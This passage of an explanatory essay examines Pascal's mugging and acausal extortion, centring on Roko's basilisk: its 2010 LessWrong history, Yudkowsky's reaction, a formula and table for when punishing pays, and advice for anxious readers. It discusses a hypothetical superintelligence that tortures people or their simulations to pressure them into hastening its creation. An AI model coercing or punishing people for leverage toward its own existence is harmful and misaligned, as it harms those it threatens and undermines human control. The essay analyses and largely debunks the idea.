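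She can apply the penalty and still respond to evidence. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, she can raise her probability from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so she pays. N cancels out, so her decision depends on how good his evidence is. Yudkowsky found this more sensible but was still uneasy about someone who pays while claiming to be almost certain that paying will do no good.

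A penalty of exactly 1/N also leaves too strong a case for paying a mugger who has no evidence, since $5 would then save one life on average. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. The selection effect would also help, because it makes a genuine threat a thousand times less likely for a settled refuser, and the mugger can no longer make up the difference by naming a larger N. Without the complexity penalty, though, the selection effect would only raise the price of saving a life from $5 to $5,000, which many people would still pay.

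Hanson's reasoning depends on counting people. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. A mugger could therefore avoid the penalty by threatening only the target with suffering that intense, and she would need a bound on utility or some other reason to refuse him.

The last option is to accept the calculation and pay, which *tactics against antipascal mugging* calls a "valid, if unpopular" solution. The target then doesn't need to work out what the mugger foresaw or why he wants $5. But she may not know whom to pay, because another mugger might offer 4↑↑↑↑4 units of utility for the same $5. She also has to consider infinitely many stranger hypotheses. If their stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sums that should give the expected utilities of paying and refusing don't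 converge, so she can't say that paying is better.

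## Can a being you have never met extort you?

Every threatener so far has told the target what he wants. In *acausal extortion*, nobody sends a message. The target imagines an agent who is far away or doesn't exist yet, works out that he would punish people for not doing what he wants, and concludes that she had better obey. The extortion is "acausal" because the agent causes nothing that reaches her and influences her only through her prediction of what he would do. The agent is usually an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. It might punish a simulation of her instead of her, so she may wonder whether she is the simulation.

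If the threatener exists in the future, the target's refusal comes before the punishment and could cause it in the ordinary way, so she would have a reason to comply even under CDT if she believed the threat. The threatener's position is the strange one, because by the time he can punish anyone, the people he wanted to influence have already made their choices.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case began in July 2010, when a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument and what followed. Yudkowsky had suggested that a safe superintelligence might act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning that it would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Roko reasoned that such a machine would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have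 committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them, because people who expected this punishment would give more.

Roko thought the machine would mainly target people who had considered this argument, because they could better simulate its reasoning. This explains the name "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. He concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI of this kind, not that his readers should give in to the threat.

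The argument drew on timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles FDT. Two agents who follow it and know enough about each other can cooperate without communicating. Roko extended this to threats. Suppose an early agent knows a later agent's program exactly and is certain that he will exist. She can see from the program that he will harm her unless she leaves him money, so she has a reason to leave it. If the later agent follows CDT, the threat fails. He would regard her choice as already fixed and wouldn't waste resources on punishing it, and she could see that in his program.

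Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument, objecting that the machine would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. In an angry comment, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail them in enough detail to give those superintelligences a motive to do it. He said the right policy, though nobody had formally proved it, was obviously to make mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignore all their blackmail. He then deleted Roko's post, which had mentioned someone having terrible nightmares about the idea, and banned the subject for several years.

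The ban drew attention to the argument. Other websites reported that LessWrong users believed it, and in 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. According to LessWrong's page, none of these accounts gave any evidence, apart from the ban, that many users believed it. LessWrong isn't a neutral source on this, but its page quotes Yudkowsky's comment at length, including the insults.

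Yudkowsky later called his outburst foolish. He wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and that nobody could benefit from reading about it. He sounded more alarmed in his 2010 comment, which said Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive" to do terrible things. But in the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he did either.

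In 2014 Yudkowsky explained why he thought the basilisk didn't work. The most obvious obstacle was that punishing people later can't cause them to have behaved differently earlier. He didn't think this settled the question, because it assumes causal decision theory (CDT), which he rejects. His other reasons also apply if the machine follows a theory like his own. He thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves a target for such blackmail, even if they tried. He also thought the machine would much prefer that people believe the threat without its having to carry it out. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might overcome the resulting mistrust, but a target has no reason to help a blackmailer make his threat credible. Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles but didn't describe them, in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could exploit.

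### What would the target have to know?

A robber tells his victim what he wants and shows her the gun, but the target of acausal extortion has to predict the threatener well enough to know what he demands and whether he would really punish her for refusing. The threat also works only if he gains by punishing her after she has already chosen, and if no rival being demands the opposite.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, illustrates the first requirement. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain to strike a specific conditional deal with an AI by simulating it. A person who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't simulating it. Raemon also quotes Andrew Critch, who expects distant civilisations to deal with each other mainly through short proofs about what they would agree to, because simulations take so much computation. If so, the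 target might not need to simulate anyone, but she would still need to know enough about the threatener to prove something about it, and nobody knows that much about a machine that doesn't exist.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) credits a LessWrong user called Interstice with the argument that many possible future AIs would compete for influence over the people who might create them. If one AI punished people for not helping it, others would have a reason to punish people for giving in to it, so a person couldn't make a well-informed decision to obey any of them. The post replies that AIs that can compete in this way should also be able to cooperate. Perhaps they could, but a person would then have to predict the terms of their agreement, which seems harder than predicting what one AI wants.

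### When would punishing pay?

Let q1 be the chance that a target complies if she expects punishment, and q0 the chance that she complies if she doesn't. G is what the threatener gains from each target who complies. As before, k is his cost of carrying out the harm, but here it is an average over all his targets, including those he leaves alone. Even if every target can foresee exactly what he will do, punishing pays only if

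(q1 − q0) × G > k.

Suppose 10% of people who expect punishment comply, and 2% of people who don't expect it do what he wants anyway. If G is 100 and k is 5, punishing gains him 0.08 × 100 = 8 per target and loses him 5, for a net gain of 3.

Real targets would mostly be guessing. Let a be the chance that a target expects punishment if he is really going to punish, and b the chance that she expects it if he isn't. The benefit of punishing then shrinks to

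(a − b) × (q1 − q0) × G.

| Targets who expect punishment if he will punish | Targets who expect it if he won't | Benefit of punishing, per target | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 | +3 |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| 31% | 30% | 0.08 | −4.92 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | −5 |

In the last row, nearly a third of the targets are frightened, and some of them comply. But he gets their help whether or not he punishes anyone, so he has no reason to spend resources on punishment. Yudkowsky made this point about a machine that would rather have people believe the threat than carry it out. With these numbers, punishing benefits him only if a is more than 62.5 percentage points higher than b.

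People who learned about the basilisk from a blog post belong in the last row or very close to it, because they would have read the same words whether or not a machine was going to punish them. A threatener who follows CDT always treats a and b as equal, because nothing he does now can change what people expected in the past. A threatener who follows FDT can count the difference between a and b, but only to the extent that his targets formed their expectations by following his actual reasoning.

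The figure for q1 − q0 may also be too high. Roko believed that the machine might punish people, and he responded by arguing that nobody should build it. If enough people reacted as he did, q1 would be lower than q0, and a threatener whose targets could predict it well would do worse by punishing.

A commenter on Raemon's post wondered why good modelling was necessary at all. If torturing people made cooperation even slightly more likely, it might be worthwhile for a machine whose existence was at stake. The condition partly supports this objection. If G were 10 million instead of 100, with everything else the same, a would have to exceed b by only about 1 in 160,000. So the condition doesn't rule out every threatener with a great deal to gain. But the increase must come from the punishment itself, not from fear that people would feel anyway. If they would have been just as afraid of a machine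 that never punished anyone, a equals b, and a larger G makes no difference.

This reassurance applies to people because they are so bad at predicting superintelligences. Another commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what might happen once advanced AI exists. Two such systems might predict each other very well, and then this argument wouldn't protect them.

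### Is it enough to resolve not to give in?

People who worry about acausal extortion often hear that they can resolve to refuse. According to LessWrong's page on the basilisk, the best general response appears to be a credible commitment never to give in to any blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar attitude in their blackmail case. Even after receiving the blackmail letter, their agent Fiona wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory (CDT) for long enough to pay, because she thinks an agent who found such ways of paying would be a tempting target and would receive more blackmail.

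The condition shows why this could work. A settled refuser is no more likely to comply if she expects punishment than if she doesn't, so her q1 equals her q0, and a threatener who knows this gains nothing by punishing her. This is strong reassurance against a strategic threatener who can recognise refusers, but it doesn't prove that refusing always works. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has shown formally how agents could reach an equilibrium without blackmail, nor has anyone shown that theories like Yudkowsky's give in to it.

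It isn't too late for a target to resolve to refuse a future threatener. He doesn't exist yet, so a resolution she makes today comes before anything he decides, and he could take it into account. In the retro blackmail case described by Soares and Fallenstein, the order was reversed, and the difficulty was that the resolution came too late. She doesn't need perfect willpower either. If she can't predict him, he has no reason to punish her, whether or not she has resolved to refuse.

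*[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager* applies the same advice to religion. It suggests responding to a god who offers heaven but ignoring one who threatens hell, even if that god exists, because the threat is extortion. A commenter objected that calling a threat extortion doesn't justify ignoring it. If the basilisk were real and nobody could prevent it, the commenter thought, cooperating would be sane under any decision theory that takes such questions seriously. This is right if the threatener would punish refusal regardless, as in the arsonist case, where FDT advises paying. Another commenter pointed out that many modern Christians regard hell more as a fact about the universe than as a punishment, in which case refusing deters nobody.

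A sound objection to "just resolve not to give in" is that some threatener might ignore the resolution. He might have committed himself first, as in a commitment race, or he might enjoy punishing people. A resolution therefore can't guarantee safety. But the possibility of such a threatener gives the target no reason to comply unless she also knows what he wants, and she has received no demand from him. A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also noted that a hostile and powerful AI might hurt people in some possible futures for reasons unrelated to acausal threats.

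The usual counter-reply is that an equally speculative being might punish people for giving in. If the target has no idea which being is more likely, she has no good reason to think that obeying makes her safer. This argument is more convincing here than it was against Pascal's mugger, because the mugger's demand is some evidence about what he will do, while here the target has only her own speculation.

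It still doesn't prove that the two possibilities balance exactly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that they don't, because a superintelligence may well appear on this planet within decades, whereas a mugger with magic powers almost certainly won't. That makes a powerful machine much more likely to exist, but it gives us very little evidence about whether the machine would punish people for what they did beforehand, or which acts it would punish. Someone who insists on multiplying every tiny remaining probability by an unlimited harm faces Pascal's mugging again, and needs one of the general remedies for it, such as bounded utility.

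### Readers caught in anxious loops

LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion, according to Raemon. In the past, other users would often explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would then ask about a case the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no amount of explanation really satisfies these people. They still worry that they may have misunderstood something and might be vulnerable.

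Many of them seem to Raemon to be in an anxiety loop, in which worrying about the problem makes them more anxious and the anxiety makes them worry more. Each answer depends on some assumption about the threatener, and a worried reader can always change the assumption. One person who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months replied that Critch's ideas had made it a bit more frightening, though Raemon had included them partly to calm people down.

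Demanding too much proof can also make reassurance impossible. A commenter on the 2026 post thought its author believed that a bad enough torture outweighs everything else, and so wanted a demonstration that acausal extortion could never happen. The commenter replied that a harm has to be likely enough as well as bad enough to matter. Anyone who wanted to investigate could try to write a program that reasons its way into giving in to such a threat, and then check each step. The commenter considered the whole subject a bad use of time for people who aren't professional decision theorists.

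Raemon advises worried readers to stop trying to understand the problem completely. They would probably do better to find something else that interests them, go outside, sleep, exercise and see their friends. They might ask a friend to take the question seriously for one or two conversations, so that they can then move on. If someone has been anxious about it for more than a month, Raemon guesses there is a more than 30% chance that depression or anxiety needing medical attention is part of the cause, and suggests seeing a psychiatrist or therapist. One reader added that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help with the anxiety.

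Raemon admits that these are first guesses, because he hadn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried and didn't know what usually helps. But he knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't troubled by extortion. Some of them work on AI safety, and others have ordinary jobs, go hiking and make music.
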